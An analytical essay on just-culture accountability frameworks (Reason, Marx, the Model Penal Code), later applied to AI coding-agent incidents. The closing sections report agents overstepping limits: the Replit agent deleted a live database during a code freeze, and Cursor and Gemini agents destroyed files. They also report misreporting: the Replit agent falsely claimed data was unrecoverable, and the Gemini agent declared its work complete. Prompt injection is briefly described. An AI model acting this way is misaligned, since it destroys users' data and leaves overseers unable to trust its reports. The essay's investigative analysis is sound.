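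When Caplan and colleagues changed an injury from temporary to permanent but kept the care the same, the share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers were specialists judging their own kind of work, much like the jury Reason recommends.

Caplan and colleagues asked for a personal judgment of "reasonable and prudent practice", which is closer to "should" than to "would", so their study doesn't quite test the substitution test. A more specific question might also leave less room for bias. In a survey based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether primary care physicians favored referral to a specialist, but changing how the condition had first presented had a substantial effect. It would therefore be sensible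 to ask jurors about one particular decision rather than the overall quality of the work.

Telling jurors to disregard the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with all the relevant information the decision maker had. Participants rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Participants who were asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, even though outcomes had affected their own.

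AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by the US government, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process of care. Hiding the outcome is easier for a national panel than for a single hospital, where the jurors may already have heard about it. Even if they haven't, they still know there is an investigation. An investigator could get around this by mixing the case with similar ones in which nothing went wrong, though this would give the jurors more work.

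### The average peer and the reasonable person

Johnston's question is what a comparable person would do. Courts deciding negligence instead consider what a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided. Reason gives the example of someone who picks up a gun, believes it is unloaded, points it at another person and pulls the trigger. If any reasonable person would have realized that the gun might be loaded, the shooter was negligent, whatever he believed. He could still be found negligent even if most people in a survey admitted that they would have made the same assumption.

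The standards are closer for skilled work. *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*, a summary of English case law, quotes the judge McNair telling the jury in a case against a doctor to apply the standard of "the ordinary skilled man" with the same special skill, not that of an ordinary member of the public. Under the quoted passage, professionals must also take reasonable care in light of what they actually know, even if an ordinary competent colleague would have known less. The same refinement makes sense in the substitution test. If the nurse had been warned about the two vials that morning, the imaginary substitute should have been warned too.

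The British Airways order to flight crews mixed the two standards by reserving discipline for acts that "no reasonably prudent employee" would have committed. One prudent colleague who would have done the same is enough to protect the pilot, so the order is almost as lenient as asking whether anyone could have done it. But careless colleagues don't count, however many there are, which at least partly addresses the problem of shared bad practice. The order left the judgment to "the Company's opinion", so the airline, not a jury of peers, decided who counted as prudent.

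The principle from *Alidair v. Taylor* that a single failure can justify dismissal is at the strict end. Reason attributes the wording to Lord Denning. WFW's *Employment Insight* (2017), a law firm's briefing, and Brightmine's *Capability and qualifications*, a guidance note for employers, attribute the standard to the Employment Appeal Tribunal. Denning sat in the higher court that upheld the tribunal's decision.

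*Alidair Ltd v Taylor* (1977), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes how Captain Taylor landed a Vickers Viscount at Guernsey in September 1975, on a fine day with unremarkable wind. The aircraft came down too sharply, bounced about 10 feet and hit the runway again so hard that the structure above the nose wheel collapsed. Nobody was seriously hurt. A board of inquiry blamed a lack of flying knowledge and found no justification for the heavy landing other than an error of judgment. The airline dismissed him.

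Taylor would probably fail Johnston's version of the test, since most qualified captains would have landed normally in that weather. He might pass if the question were whether a competent pilot could ever make such a landing. Under the tribunal's principle, neither answer would matter, because falling short of the required standard once is enough, even if every other pilot would have done the same.

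Reason's objection that this logic would eventually get every pilot sacked is strong against the principle as worded, but less convincing against the decision itself. WFW describes Taylor's record as unblemished, but according to the judgment, two or three colleagues had raised concerns about his handling of aircraft a month or two earlier, and the inquiry took these into account. Brightmine explains that the Court of Appeal also later refused to extend the principle to a probationary teacher and restricted it to cases where safety was at stake, particularly the safety of many people.

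The court was also answering a different question from Johnston's. An employer who dismisses someone for incompetence has to show that it honestly believed, on reasonable grounds, that the person was not capable of doing the job. The airline could reasonably lose confidence in Taylor's landings without deciding that he was to blame for this one. If it had found that any of its captains would have landed just as badly, it would have had less reason to blame Taylor but more reason to worry about the safety of its other flights.

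## How does David Marx separate human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior?

Johnston's substitution test compares a person with their peers, while David Marx is more interested in whether the person realized they were taking a serious risk. Marx's background was in aircraft maintenance, where he was one of the main designers of Boeing's Maintenance Error Decision Aid. After studying law, he developed software to help airlines decide whether an employee's part in a mishap warranted discipline. According to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, several US airlines had used it by 1997, with backing from the Machinists Union.

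### Four overlapping labels

Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a primer for health care executives, described four labels that people attach to blameworthy conduct:

- Human error: people generally agree that the person should have done something else, and the person inadvertently caused a bad outcome or could have done so.
- Negligence: the person failed to use the skill and care expected of a reasonably prudent professional.
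- Recklessness: the person consciously disregarded a visible, significant risk.
- Intentional rule violation: the person knowingly broke a rule, whether or not this involved taking a risk.

Several labels can apply to the same act. A physician who writes 100 mg when she means 10 mg has made an error. She may also have been negligent, since she should have noticed.

Marx's legal definitions draw on section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Negligence and recklessness both involve "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The negligent person should be aware of the risk but isn't, while the reckless person is aware of it and goes ahead. Both also require a "gross deviation" from a standard, which for recklessness is how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, and for negligence is the care that a reasonable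 person would take.

The word "unjustifiable" means that people are not reckless merely because their work is dangerous. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the code's chief drafter, who explained that a surgeon can create a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless.

Civil negligence, the kind that leads to compensation, is easier to establish than criminal negligence. According to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, the code and many jurisdictions require something worse before they treat negligence as a crime. Marx mentions both standards but doesn't always distinguish between them.

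### Three transfusion scenarios

Marx applies the four labels to three scenarios from hospital transfusion work, in order of increasing culpability.

In the first, a technologist needs blood for a patient who has stored some of their own in advance. A colleague stops her on her way to the refrigerator to ask a question. A few minutes later, she remembers that she needs two units of type A positive but forgets that they should be the patient's own, and takes two from other donors. A computer warning alerts the technologist who issues the blood, who holds it back until the right units are available.

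In the second, a new phlebotomist draws blood from Ms. Jones early in the morning, and Ms. Jones is annoyed about the bright lights. The phlebotomist knows that a strict procedure requires her to label the tubes at the bedside. But she has already checked Ms. Jones's identity and has no other tubes with her, so she turns off the lights and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse puts down an unlabeled tube nearby. The phlebotomist thinks it is one of hers that has rolled away, and labels it with Ms. Jones's details. The hospital uses that tube to determine Ms. Jones's blood type, and she has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

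In the third, two technologists are supposed to check each unit of blood before it leaves. One is at dinner, so the technologist issuing the blood should ask her supervisor to do the second check, but she and the supervisor don't get along. She skips the check and forges her absent colleague's initials. The blood happens to be correct.

| Scenario | Human error | Negligence | Recklessness | Intentional violation | Harm |
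|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten detail | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Misplaced tube | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Moderately severe reaction |
| Forged initials | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Marx calls the first technologist negligent because the hospital expects her to fetch the correct blood. This seems too harsh, because the same reasoning would make almost every slip at work negligent. She would probably not meet the code's definition, since forgetting one detail after an interruption is hardly a gross deviation from reasonable care. She may not meet the civil definition either. Marx notes that the third technologist is technically not negligent in civil law because she caused no damage, and the first technologist also caused none.

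The contrast between the other two cases matters more for his argument. Both women knowingly broke a rule, yet Marx expects most people to find the technologist far more culpable than the phlebotomist. He thinks this is because people react more to risk-taking than to rule-breaking itself. A driver who weaves between lanes makes us angrier than one who only speeds, though both break the law. But the comparison would be cleaner if the technologist had skipped the second check openly. She also forged a colleague's initials, and many readers would object to that even if the check had been pointless.

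### Why Marx leaves out the harm

Marx argues that an employer should base discipline on the risk that the person chose to take, rather than on the outcome or on whether the person broke a rule.

Marx's example of discipline based on outcomes is a points system for medication errors at Parkland Hospital in Dallas. The type of error, the method of giving the drug and the class of drug could add up to 17 points. The outcome added 5 points if there was no harm, 25 for a severe injury and 70 for a death. A nurse who scored more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence. A single harmless error could therefore score at most 22 points, while a single fatal one always scored more than 70. Marx points out that an intoxicated nurse could keep her job if she got lucky, while a well-meaning nurse could be dismissed if the patient died.

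Marx argues that people can control their choices but not when they will make an error. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knowingly takes a risk, but it has little effect on someone who doesn't intend to make a mistake. Harm is also a poor guide to how dangerously people work, because most risky choices cause no harm. In AHRQ's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx and his interviewer discuss surgeons who skip the "time out", a final pause to confirm the patient and the procedure. A surgeon can skip it many times without operating on the wrong part of the body. Under a policy of "no harm, no foul", the hospital would do nothing until a patient was injured. Marx would hold the surgeon accountable for skipping the pause, and the organization for the injury.

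Marx accepts that criminal law sometimes has to consider the outcome, since drunk drivers face much heavier penalties for killing someone than for damaging property. He explains this by saying that greater intentional harm deserves greater punishment. This doesn't fit his example very well, because a drunk driver usually intends no harm. But an employer doesn't have to decide what punishment a death deserves. Marx defines discipline as harm an authority imposes to deter future misconduct, and he leaves compensation for victims to other systems.

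Discipline based on rules is simpler. The employer asks whether the person broke a rule and, under more lenient policies, whether they did so knowingly. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration waives action against the license of a pilot who reports their own violation if it was inadvertent and other conditions are met. Marx calls this rational but sees several problems. A nurse may have to break a rule to save a patient. A disgruntled employee can cause damage by deliberately following a procedure that he knows is flawed. Knowing violations are also very common. One US airline found them in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and most came from habits whose danger the workforce had not recognized.

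Punishing all of these violations would also teach people to hide them. If the phlebotomist had expected discipline for leaving the bedside, she might have claimed she had followed the procedure. The hospital would then not have known how the wrong blood got into a tube labeled with Ms. Jones's name.

Under a policy based on risk, the employer disciplines people who knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligent people are the difficult case, and Marx quotes both sides. One argument is that they don't see the danger, so the threat of punishment can't deter them. The other, from the *Model Penal Code*'s explanatory notes, is that people who know they could be punished for carelessness have an extra reason to think before they act.

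Marx favors leniency because he thinks learning from reports is worth more than any extra caution. He says aviation and industrial safety programs have achieved "tremendous reductions" in adverse events by letting people report their mistakes safely. But he gives no figures, and these programs also rewarded safe behavior, so their success can't show what lenient discipline achieved by itself.

### From four labels to three behaviors

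The 2001 primer mentions "at-risk behaviors" only in its conclusion. By the 2007 interview, at-risk behavior was one of Marx's three main categories, alongside human error and reckless behavior. Negligence and intentional rule violation were no longer separate labels.

A human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, guidance from the US patient safety organization ECRI, recommends consoling the person and redesigning the system so that the error is less likely or does less damage. If someone keeps making errors in a job, Marx's primer allows a manager to retrain them or move them to more suitable work, provided that neither is a punishment.

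At-risk behavior is a choice that raises risk when the person does not see the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. A nurse who knows her patient may decide she doesn't need to check a second identifier. ECRI explains that such habits grow because the time saved is immediate, while any harm is usually remote. Each uneventful shift makes the shortcut feel safer, and colleagues start to copy it.

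The response to at-risk behavior is coaching, which means discussing the risk the person missed and finding out why they took the shortcut. ECRI distinguishes this from counseling, which is often the first formal step toward discipline. Repeating the rule isn't enough, because the person usually knows it already. The manager should also remove whatever encourages the shortcut. For example, if nurses leave syringes unlabeled because the ward has no labels, the ward needs to stock some.

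Reckless behavior is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, such as performing surgery while drunk. Marx supports punishing it whether or not anyone was hurt.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) reports that Marx had expanded the list to five behaviors by 2019. He added knowingly causing harm, which is sometimes justified, and purposely causing harm, which never is. These two and recklessness correspond to three of the code's four kinds of culpability. The fourth, negligence, has no category of its own. Marx would presumably treat a careless slip as human error, and a choice as at-risk behavior if the person should have seen its danger.

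At-risk behavior may include some conduct that a court would call reckless. Suppose a nurse knows that skipping a check is dangerous but sincerely believes that a busy night justifies it. Marx would coach her because she wrongly thinks the risk is justified. The code compares her choice with what a law-abiding person would have done, and its text doesn't require her to agree that the risk was unjustifiable. Marx's version is more forgiving of people who sincerely misjudge how much danger is acceptable, which makes sense if the aim is to get them to talk about those misjudgments.

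### Knowing the rule and knowing the risk

James Reason's decision tree gives a harsher result for the phlebotomist. She didn't mean to mislabel a tube, and she hadn't taken any drugs. But she was knowingly breaking a safe procedure when she made the error. Nothing in Marx's account suggests that the procedure was unavailable, unclear or wrong, and she could have kept the lights on a little longer. The tree therefore classifies her act as a "possible reckless violation" before she reaches the substitution test. Marx finds no recklessness, because she saw no significant risk in labeling the tubes at the nurses' station. In his later scheme, that choice would be at-risk behavior.

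The two verdicts may be closer than they look, because Reason's category covers only *possible* recklessness. Anyone deciding whether she was legally reckless would have to ask what danger she saw, and might well agree with Marx. Still, breaking a sound rule is enough to put her under suspicion in Reason's tree, whereas Marx requires evidence that she recognized the danger.

Reason has a fair case here. If she had labeled the tubes at the bedside, she would not have confused them with the nurse's tube. She should also have inferred from the strictness of the procedure that labeling tubes elsewhere was dangerous. Reason justifies the harsher grade by saying people should realize that violations make errors more likely, but "should realize" is how the *Model Penal Code* describes negligence, not recklessness.

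The schemes can also disagree in the other direction. In an invented example, a pharmacist notices that a prescribed dose looks dangerously high but dispenses it because he wants to go home. No rule requires him to question the dose. Marx would call his behavior reckless. In Reason's tree, the pharmacist has not knowingly broken a rule, so the substitution test comes next. If he fails it and his training was adequate, the result is a "possible negligent error", which is less serious than the phlebotomist's grade.

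| Case | Knowingly broke a rule? | Saw a serious risk? | Reason's tree | Marx's later scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist who forgot a detail | No | No | Probably a blameless error | Human error |
| Phlebotomist | Yes | No | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behavior |
| Pharmacist | No | Yes | Possible negligent error | Reckless behavior |
| Technologist who forged initials | Yes | Yes | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behavior |

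The foresight test that Reason later proposed with Alan Hobbs narrows the gap, because it covers risk as well as rules. But it depends on what an average operator would recognize as risky, so the phlebotomist could fail it even if she saw no danger herself.

Marx's question is closer to what makes an act reckless, but a manager can usually answer Reason's question about rules more easily. Training records can show that the phlebotomist had learned the labeling procedure, but no record shows whether she thought about the danger of breaking it.

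### Can a manager tell what someone saw?

The main objection to Marx's scheme is that whether an employee gets coaching or a sanction can depend on a state of mind that the manager has to infer. In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) asks what intent is, how anyone proves it and who gets to do so. He is discussing Reason's tree, but the problem is at least as serious for Marx's scheme. Dekker argues that culpability is a judgment people make after the event, not a property of the act, so a clear definition can't settle who is culpable.

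An employee can also escape blame by lying about their intentions, as the trade magazine *Fabricating & Metalworking* points out. Marx saw that punishing violations encourages people to claim that they followed the rules. Punishing only those who knew the risk gives them a similar reason to say that they didn't know. It may also penalize candor, because a nurse who admits to a moment of doubt gives her manager evidence of recklessness, while a colleague who never considered the danger gets coaching.

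The same facts can also suggest different states of mind. Cromie describes the driver in the 2013 rail crash at Santiago de Compostela in Spain, who faced 79 counts of homicide four days later. He had been traveling at twice the speed limit while on the phone, and had reportedly boasted about how fast he had driven trains. But the speeds he had boasted about were allowed on high-speed track, and the caller was a railway inspector. The driver said that he had lost concentration and wasn't sure where he was. He could have been speeding because a work call distracted him, not because he liked going fast.

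The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, is similarly ambiguous. In December 2017, when she couldn't find a prescribed sedative in an automated drug cabinet, she overrode the system and took out a paralyzing drug by mistake. Her patient died, and a jury later convicted her of negligent homicide. Her attorney claimed that overrides were fairly common at the time (Fortune, 2022). Barbara Olson works at The Just Culture Company, which teaches a five-category version of the scheme. In Betsy Lehman Center's *Q&A*, she finds it hard to see how Vaught consciously disregarded a risk that was visible to her. Olson sees a series of human errors and at-risk choices, and warns that a severe outcome often skews how people classify the behavior.

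Defenders of the scheme reply that there are outward signs of whether a person recognized the risk. ECRI suggests considering whether the behavior was normal in the group and whom it was meant to help. The phlebotomist wanted to make her patient more comfortable, while the technologist who forged the initials wanted to avoid her supervisor. Patient Safety Solutions recommends asking how likely it is that anyone else in the organization would have made the same choice. Its reviewers sometimes thought a person was reckless for turning down an alarm, then learned that many others on the unit did the same.

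This makes a version of the substitution test useful evidence about what the person perceived, but it can mislead. If everyone on a unit turns down the alarms, they may all be unaware of the danger, or they may all see it and turn the alarms down anyway. Good motives don't prove that someone was unaware of the risk either, since people sometimes knowingly take risks to help others.

In the 2007 interview, Marx agrees that the distinctions are subtle and says that an organization can't simply declare a behavior reckless. It has to teach its staff about the risk and then act consistently when they ignore it. He says everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, yet physicians on their rounds follow hand hygiene standards only about half the time and face no consequences. If a hospital has explained the danger of skipping a time out and enforced its policy, a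 surgeon who skips one can't easily claim that he saw no risk.

This is a better reply than relying on motives, because it gives the manager evidence of what the person had been told. But it also makes the line between at-risk and reckless behavior depend partly on what the local culture tolerates, so failing to wash hands could be at-risk behavior in one hospital and reckless behavior in another. Marx also found that hospital staff had radically different views about accountability depending on whether a doctor or a nurse hadn't washed their hands.

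Participants in the Spanish video study by Lorenzo and colleagues often disagreed with the researchers. They placed 40.5 percent of the behaviors they classified in the at-risk category, more than in either of the others, and explained their choices by referring to intention and foreseeability, among other things. They had at least watched the incidents on video, whereas a manager often has to reconstruct them from interviews.

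A manager who still can't tell whether an employee saw the risk could start with coaching. The employee would then know about the risk, so a repeat would be much easier to judge. The drawback is that an employee who was reckless all along could go on to hurt a patient.

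## What happens to each branch of the tree when the actor is an AI agent?

Some of Reason's questions can be easier to answer about an AI agent than about a nurse. The agent's log may contain every word the model received and every command it issued, while a manager judging a nurse's culpability has to reconstruct most of the evidence from interviews. Other questions fit agents badly because Reason wrote them for people, who choose whether to drink alcohol before a shift and bring habits from a single career.

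### Intention: what was the plan, and whose was it?

Reason's tree starts with whether the person intended the action and its consequences. For an AI agent, an investigator can look for a plan in the log and compare it with what happened, without deciding whether a model intends anything. If the agent wrote that it would remove an empty folder but its command wiped the whole drive, the action departed from the plan, as in a slip. If the command did what the plan required but the plan rested on a false assumption, the error was what Reason calls a mistake. This distinction is often easier to draw for agents than for people, who rarely write down what they are about to do.

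Sabotage requires a plan to cause harm, which for an agent could come from the user, the system prompt, a web page or the model's own output. The source matters because a model that generated the harmful plan has a different fault from one that too readily carried out a malicious user's plan, and the developer would have to train against each fault differently.

A harmful plan in the log is strong evidence of guilt, but a log without one is weaker evidence of innocence, because the chain of thought can leave out whatever produced the action.

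### Intoxication: did something corrupt the input?

The nearest counterpart to a drug is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. The hidden commands in the EchoLeak email were an example. To check for one, an investigator needs the full text of the emails, web pages and tool descriptions that reached the model.

Prompt injection is only loosely comparable to intoxication. Alcohol impairs a person at almost everything, while an injection leaves the agent's abilities intact but directs them at the wrong task, as a forged order would. Reason also grades intoxication severely because people usually take substances voluntarily, whereas an agent that summarizes someone's inbox has to read whatever arrives there. The branch still distinguishes injection from other kinds of incident, but the severe grade no longer makes sense. An investigator who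 finds an injection should continue to the substitution test, since a more resistant model might have ignored the injected instructions.

Reason's follow-up about medical reasons does apply to agents. An agent that encountered the hostile text while doing its job had a good reason to be exposed to it, unlike one that visited a website unrelated to its task.

A change that made a model worse at many tasks at once would be closer to real intoxication. Ezell and colleagues mention evidence that some direct edits to a model's parameters lower its scores on several benchmarks. But in that case the developer would have caused the impairment.

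### Procedure: was the rule in front of the agent?

For a person, Reason asks whether they knowingly broke a safe procedure and whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. For an agent, "available" has an unusually exact meaning. Apart from general rules the model absorbed in training, a rule was available only if it was in the text the model received at that step. The investigator needs that text rather than the conversation on the user's screen, because scaffolding may shorten or summarize a long conversation before sending it to the model.

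A rule can be present without affecting what the agent does. Ezell and colleagues list failing to notice relevant information and losing track of a goal among the errors that agents make. Showing that an agent "knowingly" broke a rule therefore requires more evidence than the rule's presence.

"Intelligible" covers conflicting instructions as well as vague requests. An agent might have a system prompt with instructions to sell cars and a user who asks it to research something else. Developers can train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above text from tools. If the developer has published such a ranking, the investigator can check which instruction the agent should have followed.

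A rule is unworkable if the agent can't do its task without breaking the rule. This excuse covers fewer cases for agents than for people under time pressure, because an agent can usually stop and message its user. But some agents run overnight with nobody to answer, under a limit on time or computing costs.

Of all Reason's questions, this one probably survives best. It separates cases that need different repairs, and the log can answer most of it.

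### Does training excuse every agent?

The substitution test comes after the procedure question, and an investigator may be able to run it on models as an experiment. In Reason's tree, a person who fails the test is still largely blameless if poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the failure. But everything a model tends to do comes from its training. It seems to follow that training explains every case in which an agent does worse than its peers, and that no agent could ever be graded "possible negligent error".

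The flaw in this argument is that behavior can come from training without the training being deficient. A person's habits come from genes, upbringing and schooling, and Reason's tree doesn't excuse everybody on those grounds. It excuses the technician at Clapham Junction because his employer had neglected to train him, which anyone could establish by comparing his training with what a signal technician ought to receive. An investigator can make a similar comparison for a developer by checking whether it trained the model to pause before destructive commands and tested whether the model did so. The training was deficient if competent developers take these steps and this one didn't, but the excuse fails if the developer did everything that could reasonably be expected.

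That keeps the branch from excusing every agent automatically, but it leaves the negligence grade with little meaning. A well-trained person who errs might have been able to take more care. For a model, the grade could only mean that reasonable training left behind a tendency that nobody wanted or caught. Unlike Clapham's railway managers, who did not make the technician, the developer also made the whole model and chose to release it.

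A defender of the tree can accept all this and reply that the tree can then be used to assign repairs instead of blame. If culpability is only a diagnosis, a finding of "system-induced error" means that the developer should fix the training, so it doesn't excuse anyone.

In principle this is right, but "fix the training" is too vague to be a diagnosis. It applies to every failure of every model, and could be as useless as more training for HSE's tanker driver. And a company that rents a model can't retrain it. The branch becomes useful again once the investigator splits it into parts that different people can act on:

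- The training data may have had little on the task, which only the developer can change.
- Human feedback may have rewarded the wrong behavior. Ezell and colleagues give the example of users who approve of agreeable answers over correct ones.
- The agent may have lacked a manual that the product's maker could have supplied.
- The customer may have chosen a model that was unsuitable for the job, which is a failure of selection.

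Unless its scaffolding saves notes between jobs, an agent starts every run as inexperienced as a worker on their first day at a site, even if other copies have done thousands of similar jobs.

### Whose history counts?

The last question in Reason's tree is whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. "The agent" could mean a single run, a model version or a product, and each has a different history.

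A single run has only the history in its own log. That history can still be informative, since an agent that has ignored two instructions may be about to ignore a third. But once the run ends, it will not be used again.

Copies of a model version share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. An unsafe act by one copy is therefore evidence about all of them, in a way that one pilot's error is not evidence about another pilot. Judgments about disposition should therefore usually be about the version, not the copy. But a version's incident history is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use it. Suppose a careful version wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 runs, and a careless one does so once in 10,000. After 10 million runs, the careful version will have caused about 100 deletions, while the careless version, after only 100,000 runs,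 will have caused about 10, so a manager who compared only the number of incidents would choose the careless version.

The product is the right individual when the fault lies in the scaffolding or the tools, because such a fault can persist after the company swaps the model. But a company can also update the model without changing the product's name, so an investigator who doesn't record the exact version may combine the histories of two different models.

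For an agent, it makes sense to ask this question much earlier than Reason does, because how often a version fails is close to what the investigator wants to know.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* links its system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors to the records that could confirm them. The cognitive errors fall into four groups, which Ezell and colleagues illustrate with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website:

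- Observation: it overlooks code that already does part of the job and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it doesn't grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.
- Action execution: it writes the code but leaves out the handling of errors.

These categories are finer than Reason's slips and mistakes, and they are more useful for deciding where to look. They correspond roughly to Reason's questions as follows.

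| Reason's question | Likely factors | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Decision-making, action execution | Chain of thought, responses, tool calls |
| Substances | Hostile information or tools, weak filters | Outside text the model read, scaffolding logs |
| Procedure | Task definition, system prompt | System prompt, user's requests, exact input at that step |
| Substitution | Any | Model version, settings, access for reruns |
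| Training, selection, experience | Training data, feedback, learning methods | System documentation, change logs |
| History | No direct counterpart | Versions and identifiers across many incidents |

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the model and system version, basic information about the tools, and activity logs with sensitive details removed. They want developers to keep the complete logs and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, and to give investigators access on request. They think investigators of severe incidents may also need the scaffolding code or access to the model's internals.

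Much of this evidence disappears quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt out of storage. An investigator who starts work six weeks after an incident may be unable to find out what the model had read.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

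In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit, which writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had queried the database, received empty results and then run destructive commands. It also reported, incorrectly, that the data was unrecoverable.

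SaaStr describes no plan to destroy the data and no prompt injection, so under Reason's tree the case depends on the procedure, which here was the code freeze. The freeze was a clear and sensible rule. SaaStr doesn't reproduce the agent's exact input at the moment of deletion, but the input probably included the freeze order, because in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent's later admissions refer to an order for no more changes "without explicit permission".

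Whether the freeze was workable is more debatable. SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce and that users had no way to discuss plans without exposing the app to changes. But a rule can be workable without being technically enforced, and the agent could have followed this one by reporting the empty results and waiting. On the available evidence, its act is a "possible reckless violation".

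Under Marx's scheme, the deletion could be at-risk or reckless behavior, depending on whether the agent recognized the danger. The agent's later explanation doesn't settle this. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking", which sounds like an admission of human error, but the agent said this only when Lemkin pressed it for reasons. A model answering such a question composes a new explanation from the text in its context and has no private memory of the earlier step.

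The false claim about recovery was a separate unsafe act and may deserve a different grade. SaaStr writes that the agent "lied", in quotation marks, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on restoring data. Replit did have a restore feature, and The Stack quotes a quick-start guide that describes a rollback covering database changes. If nobody had given the agent this information, its claim looks like a system-induced error, and the fix is to provide the documentation. The claim was still dangerous because Lemkin nearly believed it.

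### The Gemini agent and the missing folder

Later that month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was experimenting with AI coding tools, asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. Gemini CLI is an agent that works through a computer's command line. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes Gupta's own analysis of what followed:

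1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. Its command to create the folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It moved the files one by one. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before.
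4. Only the last file survived.

Vanlightly adds in *Remediation* that, after the moves, the agent listed the contents of the original folder, found it empty and declared that stage of the work complete. The agent did check its work, but the check couldn't show whether the files had arrived, because the folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded or destroyed them all.

Gupta had asked the agent to move the files, so it broke no rule and the procedure question does not apply. The agent's commands followed its plan, but the plan relied on a folder that didn't exist, which makes this a mistake. Reason's tree then applies the substitution test. If comparable agents would also have continued without checking that the folder existed, the error is blameless. If they would have checked, the error is system-induced, probably by a gap in training. Marx would presumably call it human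 error, since nothing suggests that the agent weighed the risk of skipping the check.

The investigator would still want to know whether the failed command produced an error message. If the message reached the model and had no effect, the agent made an observation error. If the command failed silently, as the agent later suggested according to Slashdot, the fault lies partly with the tool or the scaffolding. The database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, links to what Gupta presented as the full record of the session, which may contain the evidence.

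The Replit agent receives the worse grade even though Lemkin got his data back and Gupta lost his files for good. Similarly, the near miss at Nairobi received a worse grade than the fatal crash at Clapham.

### The Cursor deletions of 2026

Cases from Cursor, a coding product with a built-in agent, show why the choice of individual matters. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user reports that on May 13, 2026, he typed only "sync" to an agent on a live Windows server. The agent generated a command to delete a folder and its contents but got the quotation marks around the folder's location wrong, and the command caused a serious loss of data.

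Another user describes a very similar fault in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. He had asked the agent to move a folder to another drive. When it tried to delete the empty original folder, faulty quotation marks made the command target the whole C: drive. One step earlier, the agent had asked him to approve the deletion of a single file, but this command ran without his approval because he had switched on a setting that lets the agent run commands automatically.

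If these accounts are accurate, the second case is the closest thing here to a slip, because the plan to remove an empty folder was sound but the command did something else. Both users say they reconstructed events from Cursor's own logs, which are better evidence than an agent's apology, but neither investigation was independent.

One such slip would be weak evidence about the agent. But a reply to a third user, in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, links to the C: drive case as the same problem. A repeated fault suggests that the problem lies in how the product builds commands for Windows, and the maker could fix that with a check that blocks any command to delete an entire drive. If reviewers graded each run separately, they would record a series of blameless errors and miss the pattern.

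### What replaces consoling, coaching and punishing?

Marx's response to human error is to console the person and redesign the system. An investigation can proceed without consoling an agent, so only the redesign remains. After the Replit deletion, the company gave apps separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can read live data only from a copy it can't change. This protects the live data whether the agent is careless, reckless or hijacked.

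Vanlightly argues that recovery should also not depend on the agent. The Gemini agent lost files because it was wrong about their state, and it relied on the same mistaken beliefs when it tried to undo its moves. He recommends backups the agent can't alter, stored versions of the data, and a log that records each operation before it happens.

Coaching is harder to apply to an agent. A nurse who learns why a shortcut is dangerous remembers it on her next shift, but a warning typed to an agent affects only the current run unless someone adds it to the system prompt or to notes that later runs will read. Even then it may not work, as the eleven warnings in capitals suggest. The developer has to retrain the model to change the disposition itself, then test whether the change holds in situations unlike the original incident.

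Punishment deters people because they can foresee it, but there is little reason to expect it to deter a model that won't remember it in its next run. Sanctions on an agent can still prevent further harm. A company can remove the agent's access to live data, require approval for deletions, return to an earlier version or stop using the model. None of these measures requires a finding of blame, so the distinction between at-risk and reckless behavior matters less than it does for staff. It still affects how far to restrict the agent. A model that misses dangers may need a restriction in only one place, while one that recognizes them and proceeds anyway can't be trusted with access anywhere.

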